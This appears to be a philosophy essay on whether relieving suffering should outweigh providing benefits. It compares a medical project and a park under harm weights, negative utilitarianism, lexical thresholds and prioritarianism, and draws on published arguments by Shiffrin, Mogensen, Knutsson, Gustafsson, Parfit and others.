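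Rights don't fully explain the difference between the cases, because breaking an arm to save a life also interferes with the patient's body. But nearly everyone would accept a broken arm to stay alive, while a doctor can only guess whether a particular patient would accept one for a better memory. Together with the patient's rights, this explains the difference without giving harm extra weight. Shiffrin recognises that the doctor's ignorance of the patient's wishes or the patient's autonomy rights might explain the medical cases, so she also uses an example about donors, to which neither explanation applies.

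### Food and monuments

The example comes from *Preference and urgency* (Scanlon 1975). A man is willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He wants the monument more than the food, but he has a weaker claim on other people for help with the monument than for help in getting enough to eat. Shiffrin takes the example to show that donors may reasonably favour relieving harm over providing pure benefits, though the man may just as reasonably put the monument first when he spends his own money.

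This is much closer to the choice between R and B. Nobody gets injured, the donor knows what the man wants, and donors may direct their help as they like. But the example compares how much the man wants two things, whereas R and B differ in how much they improve people's lives. Unless well-being consists in getting what one wants, a decent diet may do more for him than the monument. In that case, a funder who used the plain sum would also pay for the food.

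The example supports giving extra weight to relieving harm only if the food would still have the stronger claim when the monument would improve the man's life just as much, and it is not obvious that it would. If both gifts would do him equal good and he preferred the monument, a donor who insisted on food would override his wishes without making him any better off. The donor might have other reasons for refusing the monument, such as not believing in the god, but these have nothing to do with harm.

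Scanlon was cautious about what the example shows. He called a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it depends only on their preferences, and objective otherwise. We seem to use an objective standard when we judge how urgent a claim is, because subjective ones give very counterintuitive results. But he thought the reasons for using an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular.

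Shiffrin does not require us to relieve all harm before providing any benefit. There is nearly always some harm left to relieve, but she thinks that legitimate personal relationships, the good character that goes with benevolence, and people's freedom to pursue their own ends may permit them to provide some benefits anyway. She says this protects her view from the objection to stricter views that an overriding duty to relieve harm would demand too much, for which she refers to James Griffin's *Is Unhappiness Morally More Important Than Happiness?* (1979).

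These permissions rest mostly on personal ties and aims, so they give little help to an impartial allocator, which needs to know whether a larger benefit can give a stronger reason than a smaller harm. Shiffrin's view doesn't depend on the answer, though she says other asymmetries she discusses suggest that benefits don't give stronger reasons merely by being larger. She also concedes that it is obscure what makes a harm and a benefit comparable in size, but says she needs only rough comparisons, such as between minor harms and minor benefits. If she is right, R beats a park that does roughly as much good, but not necessarily one that does twice as much.

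### Equally intense pain and pleasure

Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that pain is more bad for the person who feels it than an equally intense pleasure is good for them. He calls this a prudential asymmetry and distinguishes it from two moral claims, that we have a stronger obligation to prevent suffering than to cause happiness, and that suffering makes the world worse by more than equally intense happiness makes it better.

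The prudential claim makes sense only if we can compare the intensity of a pain and a pleasure without first deciding how bad or good they are. Mathison draws here on Thomas Hurka's *Asymmetries in Value* (2010). We understand comparisons of intensity between being tortured and eating a jelly bean, and pains and pleasures of similar intensity take up similar amounts of attention. Mathison suggests that the pleasure of a morning coffee might be about as intense as the unpleasantness of cough syrup.

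The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld defends the same asymmetry by asking us to imagine a drug that produces pleasure as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. If pain and pleasure mattered equally, inventing the drug would be as great an advance as inventing anaesthesia, but few people would think so, even if the same person stood to receive both. Mathison accepts the conclusion but sees a weakness in the argument, because the worst pains are more intense than any pleasure humans can feel. Someone who tries to imagine a pleasure as intense as the pain of surgery without anaesthesia probably imagines a weaker one, and then correctly judges that it matters less.

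Mathison avoids this problem by comparing pains only with other pains, and pleasures only with other pleasures. Mayerfeld judged a lifetime of bleakness and mild misery less bad than twelve hours of extreme torture. If so, the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. But twelve hours of euphoria do not seem better than a lifetime of mild pleasure, so the value of pleasure doesn't rise in the same way. Mathison concludes that pain and pleasure are asymmetrical.

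This argument needs another premise. Comparing pains with each other can show that pain gets worse more and more steeply as it intensifies, but it can't show how bad any pain is compared with how good any pleasure is. For that, we would also have to know how pain and pleasure compare at some intensity. Very mild pains and equally mild pleasures plausibly cancel out, at least roughly. If they do, severe pain is much worse than equally intense pleasure is good, while a slight headache is hardly worse than an equally mild pleasure is good. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support giving all pain the same weight.

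*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* gives a different explanation, which is that pain is partly self-defeating because it motivates people to pursue certain ends while distracting them from doing so. This would make pain worse for people in the short term than an equal quantity of pleasure is good for them.

Neither explanation gives a funder a reason to set *w* above 1. If the figures for R measured the intensity of the patients' pain, Mathison's argument would be a reason to increase them. But they already reflect how much each change matters to the person, so doubling them because pain is worse than pleasure is good would count the same fact twice. Woodard also distinguishes whether equal quantities of goods and bads contribute equally to a person's well-being from whether equal quantities of well-being and ill-being contribute equally to moral value. Only an asymmetry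 of the second kind could justify a harm weight.

Mathison takes no position on the two moral asymmetries but reports others' views. W. D. Ross thought only a substantially greater pleasure for someone else could justify inflicting pain on one person. That principle is about causing pain, so it doesn't distinguish R from B, but Ross also thought we have a stronger obligation to prevent pain than to produce pleasure. Karl Popper wrote that suffering makes a "direct moral appeal" for help, and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. H. B. Acton broadly agreed, but allowed that making a happy man happier could sometimes be more urgent than relieving suffering that another man had brought on himself. Mathison lists Henry Sidgwick, J. J. C. Smart and Griffin among those who defend symmetry.

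He complains that both sides rarely do more than call their view self-evident. G. E. Moore observed that we have no right to assume that ethical truths are symmetrical just because symmetry would make ethics simpler. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they are asymmetrical either. As Mathison reports them, none of these philosophers proposes a number for *w*. Ross's "substantially greater" might mean twice as much or ten times as much, and the ranking of R and B depends on which he meant.

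### Whether evolution explains why pain seems stronger

People's sense that suffering matters more may come from the worst pains being more intense than the best pleasures. Carl Shulman's *Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?* (2012) gives an evolutionary explanation for this difference. A deadly injury can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while a single act of sex gives it only a chance of one pregnancy. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the pain of a serious injury stronger than the pleasure of an orgasm. Shulman sees no problem with the idea of much more intense pleasures, which could make up for great pains.

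Critics of giving suffering extra weight use this explanation to argue that we can't trust our intuition that no pleasure could compensate for terrible pain. They say that we have all felt or seen such pain but nobody has felt an equally intense pleasure, and that if we knew both, we would weigh them equally.

Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion. He agrees that severe pains tend to be more intense than severe pleasures in evolved animals, and that other kinds of minds might feel both equally. Many processes involved in pain have counterparts in pleasure. For example, both hold one's attention and teach one what to do in future. But he thinks preventing suffering would still be more urgent than creating equally intense happiness.

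Tomasik tests this with a button that would create one person in torment and two people in bliss, and he finds it obvious that nobody should press it. Since it may be impossible to imagine bliss as intense as torture, he suggests a milder version with one person terrified during an interrogation and two people kissing after a long separation. If the three experiences were equally intense and mattered equally to the people having them, and nothing else affected the decision, someone who refused to press the button would be using a weight above 2. He concedes that the terror is probably still more intense than the joy. Other things may also affect the decision, such as reluctance to bring a suffering person into existence, or the unfairness of one person suffering while two others are happy. An impartial allocator choosing between R and B creates nobody, so the button is weak evidence about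 how it should choose.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* suggests that evolution may have motivated our ancestors mainly through cravings and needs. Pleasure might then be only the relief of those cravings and needs, and there would be no positive state for suffering to outweigh. The Center also argues that even if pleasure and suffering were equally intense, it would not follow that they matter equally. It cites people who say they have experienced intense bliss and still think suffering matters more. One of them, the meditator Roger Thisdell, denies that pleasure is a positive state at all. The Center also suggests that evolution may have biased us in the opposite direction, because creatures with a strong drive to survive have a motive to believe that the good in life makes up for the bad.

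The reports of bliss come from a few people, and others who have felt great pleasure might disagree. The suggestion about survival is no better supported than the bias it is meant to offset. The Center's point about equal intensity seems correct, because explaining why pains are so intense doesn't show how to weigh a pain against an equally intense pleasure. The evolutionary explanation does make our reaction to torture a poor guide to *w*, since that reaction may reflect only how intense torture is, but it gives no independent reason to think that *w* is 1.

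### Bradley's dilemma

Bradley argues that there is no acceptable way to state a general asymmetry between harm and benefit. He rejects all three options open to its defenders: that any harm takes priority over any benefit, that harms and benefits lie on a single scale of well-being but harms count for more, and that there is no single scale.

He rejects the first, a form of lexical priority, because it implies that there is more reason to prevent a very minor, slightly painful injury than to make a great advance in human knowledge that would never prevent any harm.

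The second option uses a harm weight. This weight is meaningful only if its defenders say when a good and a bad are the same size. Bradley suggests that they are the same size if a life with both would contain as much well-being as a life with neither, other things being equal. A good and a bad of the same size then affect a person's well-being equally, but the bad gives a stronger reason for action.

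This causes trouble when the goods and bads belong to one person. Suppose a demanding expedition would give someone 10 units of good and 9 units of bad, and staying at home would give her neither. The expedition would make her life better by 1 unit. But if each bad has a weight of 2, the expedition scores 10 − 2 × 9 = −8, while staying at home scores 0. On this view, she should stay at home even though she would be worse off. Bradley thinks this can't be right, and it is hard to disagree. He considers whether it matters that the well-being is one's own, a question Griffin also discussed in 1979. Someone who arranged the expedition for another person might need to ask her first, but this could be because of her rights, as with the massage, and she wouldn't need permission to choose the expedition for herself.

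A lower weight makes the problem rarer but does not remove it. At a weight of 1.2, the expedition still scores −0.8, and for any weight above 1, some combination of goods and bads would improve a life but score below zero.

The third option is to deny that harms and benefits lie in opposite directions on a single scale. Bradley finds hints of this in Shiffrin, who suggests identifying harms with a list of evils, such as broken limbs and pain, and benefits with a separate list of goods, such as sensual pleasure and nonessential knowledge. Shriver (2014) offers some support from neuroscience, arguing that pleasure and pain are two different types of experience and not opposite ends of one scale. But Bradley says that without a common scale, asking how much benefit equals a given harm is like asking how many apples equal an orange. It would then make no sense to say that harms give stronger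 reasons than equal benefits, because no benefit could equal a harm.

Bradley allows that the third option could make sense if there were some other way to match harms with benefits. Hurka's comparison of intensities may provide one for pain and pleasure. Someone could hold that relieving a pain gives a stronger reason than providing an equally intense pleasure, without placing the two on a scale of well-being. But this wouldn't cover the advance in knowledge, or a park that improved people's friendships, because such goods need not have any intensity. A funder also couldn't use it to choose between R and B, since their figures are not intensities.

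A funder can defend the second option more easily than Bradley's argument suggests. In both of his cases, improving one's own life and improving someone else's, the goods compensate the same person who bears the bads. R and B affect different people, so if the funder chooses B, the residents' enjoyment of the park does nothing for the patients who stay at −6. A funder can therefore accept that 10 units of good outweigh 9 units of bad for one person, and still doubt that 10 units of good for one person outweigh 9 units of bad for another. The harm weight just has to treat these two comparisons differently.

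### Weighting a person's overall level

One way to do this is to add up each person's goods and bads first, and apply the weight only if the total is below zero. The expedition leaves the traveller at +1, so it scores 1 and beats staying at home. R and B still tie at a weight of 2, because their figures are already overall levels.

Applying the weight to overall levels solves Bradley's problem within the period that the funder measures, but bad things in good lives no longer get extra weight. The hay fever clinic and the concerts have the same totals as B and R, but the clinic removes bads from good lives and the concerts add goods to bad ones. If the weight applies to separate bads, the clinic is worth 1,000*w* and the concerts 500, so the clinic is worth more at any weight of 1 or more. If the weight applies to overall levels, the concerts are worth 500*w* and the clinic 1,000, so the concerts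 are worth more at any weight above 2. Similarly, a funder who uses overall levels can agree with Shiffrin that a billionaire's broken leg is a harm, but has to give a unit of relief for her the same weight as a unit of any other improvement to her life.

The result also depends on the period over which welfare is measured. Suppose an operation would change one month of someone's life from 0 to −9 and the next from 0 to +10. She would be 1 unit better off over the two months, but a funder who measured each month separately and gave welfare below zero a weight of 2 would score the operation at −8. Measuring two months at a time avoids this, but the same problem can arise between two years, or between youth and old age. Only lifetime totals avoid it completely. However, if R's patients have lifetime totals above zero with or without treatment, using those totals would give R no extra weight,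 and B would outscore R by 1,000 to 500.

The problem also arises under uncertainty, even with lifetime totals. Suppose a treatment has an even chance of leaving someone at +10 or at −9, and she would be at 0 without it. On average it would make her 0.5 units better off, so it could be reasonable for her to accept it for her own sake. But if the funder gives negative totals a weight of 2, the average score is (10 − 18)/2 = −4, and the funder would refuse to pay for the treatment.

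A funder who gives extra weight to relieving harm also has to know where zero is, which the plain sum doesn't require. If everyone in the example were 3 units better off than in the table, R would take its patients from −3 to +2 and be worth 300*w* + 200. The weight at which it tied with B would then rise from 2 to about 2.7. If everyone were 6 units better off, R would take its patients from 0 to +5, and no weight would make it beat B. Each patient gains 5 units in all three versions. A funder could therefore be sure of the size of R's benefits and still not know how much they should count, because they weren't sure whether a year of severe illness was slightly bad or slightly good overall.

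The weight is also the same everywhere below zero. Raising someone from −6 to −5 counts for *w*, as does raising someone from −1 to 0, but raising someone from 0 to +1 counts for only 1. If *w* is 2, a funder would be indifferent between helping the patient at −6 and the one at −1, but would give the one at −1 twice the priority of a neighbour at 0. This seems odd if the reason for favouring R was that its patients are so badly off, because the patient at −1 is much closer in condition to the neighbour than to the patient at −6.

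## Suffering that no amount of benefit can outweigh

If the harm weight is finite, a large enough park beats R. Some philosophers think that at least some suffering has lexical priority over benefits, which means that no amount of benefit can outweigh it. If the suffering of R's patients is of this kind, there is no break-even ratio, and a funder should choose R even if the park would serve everyone on Earth.

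### All suffering, or only the worst

The best-known view of this kind is negative utilitarianism. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) discusses its strict form, on which an act is right if and only if no other available act would leave a smaller total of negative well-being, and positive well-being does not count. R removes 500 units of negative well-being and B removes none, so R is better however large the park is. But B is also only as good as doing nothing, so the funder would have no reason to build the park even if it were free. Griffin and others have objected to this implication. Knutsson replies that in practice the funder could always try to prevent severe suffering instead, and that people with more positive well-being tend to suffer less. Neither reply gives the residents' enjoyment any value of its own.

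A milder version uses positive well-being to break ties, so all suffering has lexical priority over all happiness. On this version, B is better than doing nothing but worse than any project that relieves any suffering. Gustafsson (2022) mentions it in *Against negative utilitarianism* as a way to block some objections to the strict form.

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) discusses a view that gives priority only to suffering beyond a certain depth, called lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, a name Mogensen takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. On this view, the choice between R and B depends on where the threshold is. If it is at −5, R lifts 100 people from below it and B lifts nobody, so R is better however large B is. If it is at −8, R's patients are not badly enough off to have priority, and the funder has to use whatever weight it gives to milder suffering. At a weight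 of 1, B is better by 1,000 to 500.

| | R or B | B or nothing | B, or raising one person from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only suffering counts | R at any size of B | Tie | The one person |
| All suffering has priority | R at any size of B | B | The one person |
| Suffering below −5 has priority | R at any size of B | B | B, at any harm weight below 1,000 |
| Suffering below −8 has priority | Depends on the harm weight | B | B, at any harm weight below 1,000 |

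People usually trace these views to Karl Popper. *Negative Utilitarianism and Justice* (Contestabile, 2005) takes as a starting point his denial that pleasure can outweigh pain, and above all that one man's pleasure can outweigh another man's pain. Popper also wanted to replace the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all", which, taken literally, is the strict form of the view. But someone who prefers R to every possible park needs only the weaker claim that one person's pleasure can't outweigh another person's pain.

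Ord wrote in 2013 that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) responds with a list of philosophers whose views differ considerably in strength. He includes Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist because they called themselves "members of the negative utilitarian family", but they meant that unhappiness has greater weight than happiness, which is compatible with a finite harm weight. In his 2019 paper, Knutsson counts the same two among the critics of the strict form. Ingemar Hedenius came closer to lexical priority, since he could not see how any amount of good could counterbalance certain evils.

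Knutsson himself gives positive well-being no weight because he believes there is none. He reports that even his major accomplishments have mostly brought relief, and never a feeling he would call above neutral. If he is right, the figures for R and B must be wrong, because nobody can be at +4. Suppose we subtract 5 from every level, which keeps every gain the same but leaves nobody above 0. R then raises its patients from −11 to −6, and B raises its residents from −1 to 0. B now removes 1,000 units of negative well-being and R removes 500, so a funder who minimises total suffering should build the park. Denying that pleasure is a positive state therefore favours R only if the park does less for people than the figures assume.

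### Mogensen's derivation

Mogensen shows that the threshold view follows from premises that many people would accept, though he does not claim that the view is true. His version is about whole lives and adding people to a population, so it doesn't directly rank R and B, which create nobody and change a single year. But each premise has a close counterpart about years, and someone who accepts the argument about lives would need a reason to reject the one about years.

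Let *T* be the level of a tortured life and *M* the level of a life that is only just not worth living. *n*[*M*] is a population of *n* people at level *M*, and *X* + *Y* combines two populations. *X* ≽ *Y* means that *X* is morally at least as good as *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* means that *X* is better. The two main premises are:

- **Agony:** there is some number *m* such that, for every number *n*, *n*[*M*] ≻ *m*[*T*]. Some population of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living.
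- **Outweighing:** for any population *X* and any population *Y* of good lives, there is some *n* such that *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *n*[*M*]. Enough barely bad lives outweigh any added good lives.

Mogensen also assumes three structural principles. Completeness means that, of any two populations, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*. Separability means that *X* ≽ *Y* if and only if *X* + *Z* ≽ *Y* + *Z*, so people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

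The argument begins by reducing the *m* tortured lives to one. Suppose that a single tortured life were not worse than every number of barely bad lives. By completeness, there would be some number *k* for which

[*T*] ≽ *k*[*M*].

Adding one tortured life to both sides gives 2[*T*] ≽ *k*[*M*] + [*T*]. Adding *k* barely bad lives to both sides of the original line gives *k*[*M*] + [*T*] ≽ 2*k*[*M*]. By transitivity, 2[*T*] ≽ 2*k*[*M*]. Repeating these steps gives *m*[*T*] ≽ *mk*[*M*], which contradicts the agony premise. For example, if *m* is ten billion and one tortured life were no worse than a million barely bad ones, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion barely bad ones. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives.

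The rest is short. Take any existing population *X* and any number of good lives *Y*:

1. *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *n*[*M*] for some *n*, by the outweighing premise.
2. *n*[*M*] ≻ [*T*], as just shown.
3. *X* + *Y* + *n*[*M*] ≻ *X* + *Y* + [*T*], from 2 by separability.
4. *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + [*T*], from 1 and 3 by transitivity.

It is therefore better to add nobody than to add one tortured life along with any number of good lives, however good they are.

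### What it costs to reject a premise

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Giving up separability would make the value of adding people depend on lives that nobody can now affect, such as those of ancient Egyptians, and he quotes Derek Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

He finds completeness easier to give up, since some populations may be neither better than, worse than, nor as good as others. But the argument needs completeness only to reduce the number of tortured lives from *m* to one. Without it, *m* tortured lives still outweigh any number of good ones. With even one tortured life, no number of good lives can make the outcome at least as good as before, although the outcome isn't necessarily worse.

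In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel defends a view with this structure. Suppose a prisoner will be tortured for years, and we can either spare her a few hours of it or cure the minor headaches of a very large number of people. Nebel thinks either choice may be permissible, but that if we could spare her a whole year, it would be wrong to cure the headaches instead, however many there were. On a view like this, a funder would never be wrong to relieve extreme suffering, but would be obliged to do so only if the amount it could relieve was large enough.

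The most natural way to reject the agony premise is to accept the reverse repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any number of people in lifelong agony, some larger number of lives that are almost worth living would be worse. The plain sum implies this, and so does any finite harm weight. Some philosophers don't find it repugnant. One could instead hold that neither population is worse, but Mogensen shows that this again means giving up completeness, provided that adding a life not worth living always makes things worse. Holding that neither is worse also implies that the sudden end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, even if everyone else in that future lived in bliss.

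Rejecting the outweighing premise means holding that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of barely bad lives. Mogensen describes a theory with this implication, lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life one score for deep goods, such as autonomy or meaning, and another for trivial goods. The theory adds up each score across people and compares the deep totals first. Whether the premise is true could matter a great deal for how we judge the current world. The United States produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. If their lives are barely not worth living and the premise is true, enough such lives could outweigh all human happiness. If the premise is false, they may not outweigh the best human lives.

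This theory offers little support for the park, though. A park in a comfortable town probably adds mostly to the trivial score, while severe chronic illness may well take away people's autonomy. If so, R is still better than a park of any size.

### Omelas

In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one starving child in a locked room. If anyone rescued the child, the city's prosperity and beauty would vanish. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave and never return. Readers who sympathise with those who leave may seem to believe that no amount of happiness makes up for such suffering. Mayerfeld draws this lesson from a similar case by William James.

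Mogensen disagrees. He thinks we sympathise with the people who leave because we judge that the city wrongs the child and that they want no part in that wrong. Their leaving does the child no good. He tests this by changing the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness does not come from her suffering, though rescuing her would still destroy that happiness. He then no longer finds it obvious that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. Mayerfeld reports that a similar change does not alter his own reaction to James's case.

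The altered story is closer to R and B, because the residents would not get their park by making the patients ill. People's reactions to the altered story vary, so Omelas gives a funder little reason to accept lexical priority.

### Destroying the world

Mogensen thinks the biggest problem with the threshold view is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. Some future lives will almost certainly be terrible, and on this view no number of good lives could make up for them. He suggests two ways to soften this implication. The threshold could be so low that we can't be confident anyone will ever live below it. The view is also about which outcomes are better, not about what anyone should do, so there may be other strong reasons to preserve humanity.

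The strict form of negative utilitarianism is a theory of right action, so it cannot avoid the objection in this way. It implies that anyone who could painlessly kill everyone would have a duty to do so, because the dead do not suffer. Hedenius raised this problem against his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart gave the best-known English version in 1958. Ord adds that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world even by violent means, since the suffering involved would be small compared with that of everyday life.

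Knutsson answers that maximising total well-being has implications at least as bad. Suppose the world has become a paradise without suffering, and someone could kill everyone in it and replace them with slightly happier beings. A utilitarian who maximises the total should do it. Knutsson finds this harder to defend than killing to prevent suffering, which at least resembles putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit murder. Both traditional and negative utilitarians can add that killing everyone is unlikely ever to be the best act in practice. For a negative utilitarian, one reason is that wild animals would go on suffering with no humans left to help them.

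This is a good reply to anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism in favour of the plain sum, but not to someone who rejects both because they think killing innocent people is wrong whatever the results. A funder that chooses R kills nobody, and it could combine lexical priority for severe suffering with an absolute ban on killing. But if it accepted Mogensen's conclusion, it would still have to regard a painless natural end to all life as an improvement whenever even one future life would fall below the threshold. Many people will find that hard to believe too.

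### Bliss with a pinprick

Gustafsson accepts that many objections to negative utilitarianism apply equally to simply summing pleasure and pain, and looks for one that does not. In one outcome, everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person gets a century of torture and everyone else gets a century with neither pleasure nor pain. If there are enough people, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so negative utilitarianism favours the second outcome. Letting pleasure break ties doesn't help, because the totals of pain are not tied. Yet the first outcome seems better for everyone, is more equal and contains no torture.

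Vinding (2022), in *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against negative utilitarianism”*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, points out that the threshold view implies the opposite, since no number of pinpricks can be worse than torture if torture is below the threshold and pinpricks are above it. He also offers counterexamples to the plain sum, one of which compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of neutral experience followed by a tiny pain. In the second, one person suffers a century of torture while everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains, fifty years of equally intense tiny pleasures and then two more tiny pleasures. With enough people, the plain sum is higher in the second outcome.

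Gustafsson replies that anyone who finds this absurd is probably imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding objects that this reply ignores the torture and assumes the disputed claim that a tiny pleasure can make up for a tiny pain. In a harsher version, everyone else gets fifty years of torture, fifty years of correspondingly intense pleasure and one extra tiny pleasure. Vinding cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45 per cent would not accept one minute of intense suffering, no matter how many happy years they got in exchange.

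Vinding's cases count against the plain sum, but in them the plain sum favours torture because everyone except the victim is slightly better off by its own measure. In Gustafsson's case, negative utilitarianism favours the torture even though every person is worse off by ordinary standards. Vinding replies that Epicureans and many Buddhists think a life without pain is better than a blissful life with a pinprick in it. Most people would probably disagree, and for them Gustafsson's case is a strong reason to reject lexical priority for *all* suffering.

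### From severe pain to mild pain in small steps

Gustafsson gives a different argument against the threshold view, based on a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss, but one person then has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the second, everyone has a century of pain just short of severe. The threshold view implies that we should choose the second. Similarly, a funder with a sharp threshold at −5 would have to raise one person from −5.1 to −4.9 before raising a million people from −4.9 to +5.

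The underlying problem is that pain varies by degrees. Suppose there are a hundred pains, each slightly milder than the one before, running from torture to a pinprick. For any number of people with one of these pains, it seems that some larger number with the next milder pain would be worse. If so, transitivity implies that enough pinpricks are worse than torture. Anyone who denies this must accept that, at some point in the series, no number of people with the milder pain would be worse than a certain number with the pain just before it. Ord calls this "a very strange discontinuity".

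Knutsson replies that the boundary need not be sharp. Some people are bald and others are not, but nobody thinks that a single hair makes the difference. Nebel gives a similar answer to the corresponding argument about good lives. It seems incredible that one life could be excellent and an almost identical one not, but every theory that uses vague terms has this problem. He adds that if some outcomes are incomparable, the change can be more gradual. At some point in the series, having more people with the milder pain would stop being worse without necessarily being better.

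Vinding goes further and claims that nearly every theory has a jump of this kind. Even if we simply add up the value of experiences, a barely noticeable pain matters more than any number of neutral ones. That comparison is less convincing, because neutral experiences contain nothing bad to add up, whereas pains just short of the threshold are bad. Vagueness explains why nobody can find the boundary, but a funder still has to decide which patients have priority over any number of others, and those just above the boundary will hardly differ from those it turns away.

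Knutsson also describes replacing the threshold in suffering with a ceiling on the value of happiness. If the world's happiness could never be worth more than 1 million units, it could not make up for suffering worth 2 million. This doesn't ensure that R is the better project, since R relieves only 500 units and a park might outweigh that long before happiness reached its ceiling. A ceiling is also incompatible with separability, because the park's value would depend on how much happiness already existed elsewhere, even on distant planets.

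### Small probabilities

R and B are certain to work, but real projects are not, and lexical priority is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a funder can either build the park, which will certainly succeed, or pay for research that might relieve suffering below the threshold. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how likely relief must be for the priority to apply, and finds a problem with every answer.

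If relieving severe suffering takes priority whenever there is any chance of success, the funder should spend everything on it, however unlikely each project is to succeed, because there is almost always some chance that one more will work. If it takes priority only when success is certain, the priority never applies. The only other option is to set a minimum probability, say 10 per cent. Suppose two laboratories each have an independent 9 per cent chance of success. Neither grant reaches the minimum on its own, so a large enough park is better than either. But the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent, so the two grants together are better than any park. The funder should therefore reject both grants if they are considered separately, but make both if they are considered together. Huemer's own example has a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists,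 each of whom might produce a masterpiece.

Nebel avoids the contradiction by applying the minimum only to what a funder *must* do. The funder must support the research above the minimum, but may choose either option below it. The funder is then obliged to make both grants together, but has no separate duty to make each one. He compares this to promising a cookie to each of two children. Someone who has already eaten one of the cookies has broken the promise, and perhaps does no further wrong by eating the other. Nebel's view implies that a funder may always prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of relieving terrible suffering to a certain benefit for any number of people. He admits that this seems too permissive, but thinks tiny probabilities cause problems for standard decision theory as well.

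Treating severe suffering as infinitely bad fails because it makes every risk of that suffering equally bad, however small, as Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that each cure a fatal disease but have chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. She should obviously use the safest. But if death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so all three drugs are equally bad.

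Measuring severe and mild harms on separate scales solves that problem. The doctor compares the expected number of deaths first and picks the safest drug. But even the slightest difference in the risk of death would still override everything else, so Smith also needs a rule for ignoring very small risks. He credits both ideas to Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020). A thousand negligible risks may together make a large one, though, and Smith warns that such a rule could at worst make the whole framework fail. He proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, instead of how improbable it is.

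Uncertainty also undermines the claim that R takes priority over B however large B is. As Nebel notes, benefits that seem trivial have some chance of leading to important ones. Suppose the threshold is −5 and the park would keep one resident in 1,000 from falling into a depression below it. A park for 1,000 people would prevent one such case, while R would lift 100 patients above the threshold. But a park for 200,000 people would prevent 200 cases, so a funder who gave lexical priority to minimizing the number of people below the threshold would have to choose the park.

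## Priority for people who are worse off

According to the priority view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are (Parfit 1997, *Equality and Priority*). The moral weight of a benefit falls gradually as the recipient's level rises. The view therefore gives a patient at −6 more priority than one at −1, which a harm weight does not, and it avoids a lexical threshold, which can put two nearly identical patients into different categories. A large enough benefit to people who are better off can still outweigh a smaller one to people who are worse off.

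Parfit begins with a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit's figures for how well off the first and second child would be are 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. Nagel calls choosing the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit suspects that Nagel is really moved by how badly off the second child is, and would find helping that child just as urgent if there were no healthy sibling.

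The priority view is therefore concerned with how badly off people are, not with how they compare with others. Parfit draws an analogy with people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe because of the altitude and would struggle just as much if nobody were below them. If a storm brought B's 1,000 residents down to −6, level with R's patients, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to call this an improvement in one way. On the priority view, it would not be good in any way, because nobody benefits. Parfit thinks this "levelling down objection" has great force against egalitarians, though he does not think it decisive.

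*Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003) shows why priority for people who are worse off should not be absolute. In its example, one person has a welfare level of 8.9 and is in serious pain, while 1,000 others are at 9.1 and in pain almost as serious. If the worst-off person always came first, we would have to give her a chocolate, which would raise her to 9, instead of raising all the others to 100.

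### How steep the priority is

On the priority view, the value of an outcome is a sum over everyone affected:

value = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

Here u is a person's level of well-being, and f is a function that always increases, but at a decreasing rate. Arneson, in *Prioritarianism*, identifies the condition that gives f this shape. Under this condition, moving one unit of well-being from a resident at +4 to a patient at −6, with nothing lost, would improve the outcome even though the sum of well-being would stay the same.

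A simple function of the right shape is f(u) = 1 − e^(−ku), where k sets how steep the priority is. At k = 0.1, the weight of a small gain halves with about every 7 units that the recipient's level rises. At k = 0.05, it halves with about every 14. The scores for the two projects are:

R = 100 × [f(−1) − f(−6)] = 100 × (e^(6k) − e^k)

B = 1,000 × [f(5) − f(4)] = 1,000 × (e^(−4k) − e^(−5k))

| k | R | B | Break-even ratio | Residents needed for a tie |
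|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.9 | 39.9 | 1.5 | 748 |
| 0.1 | 71.7 | 63.8 | 2.2 | 1,124 |
| 0.2 | 209.9 | 81.4 | 5.2 | 2,577 |

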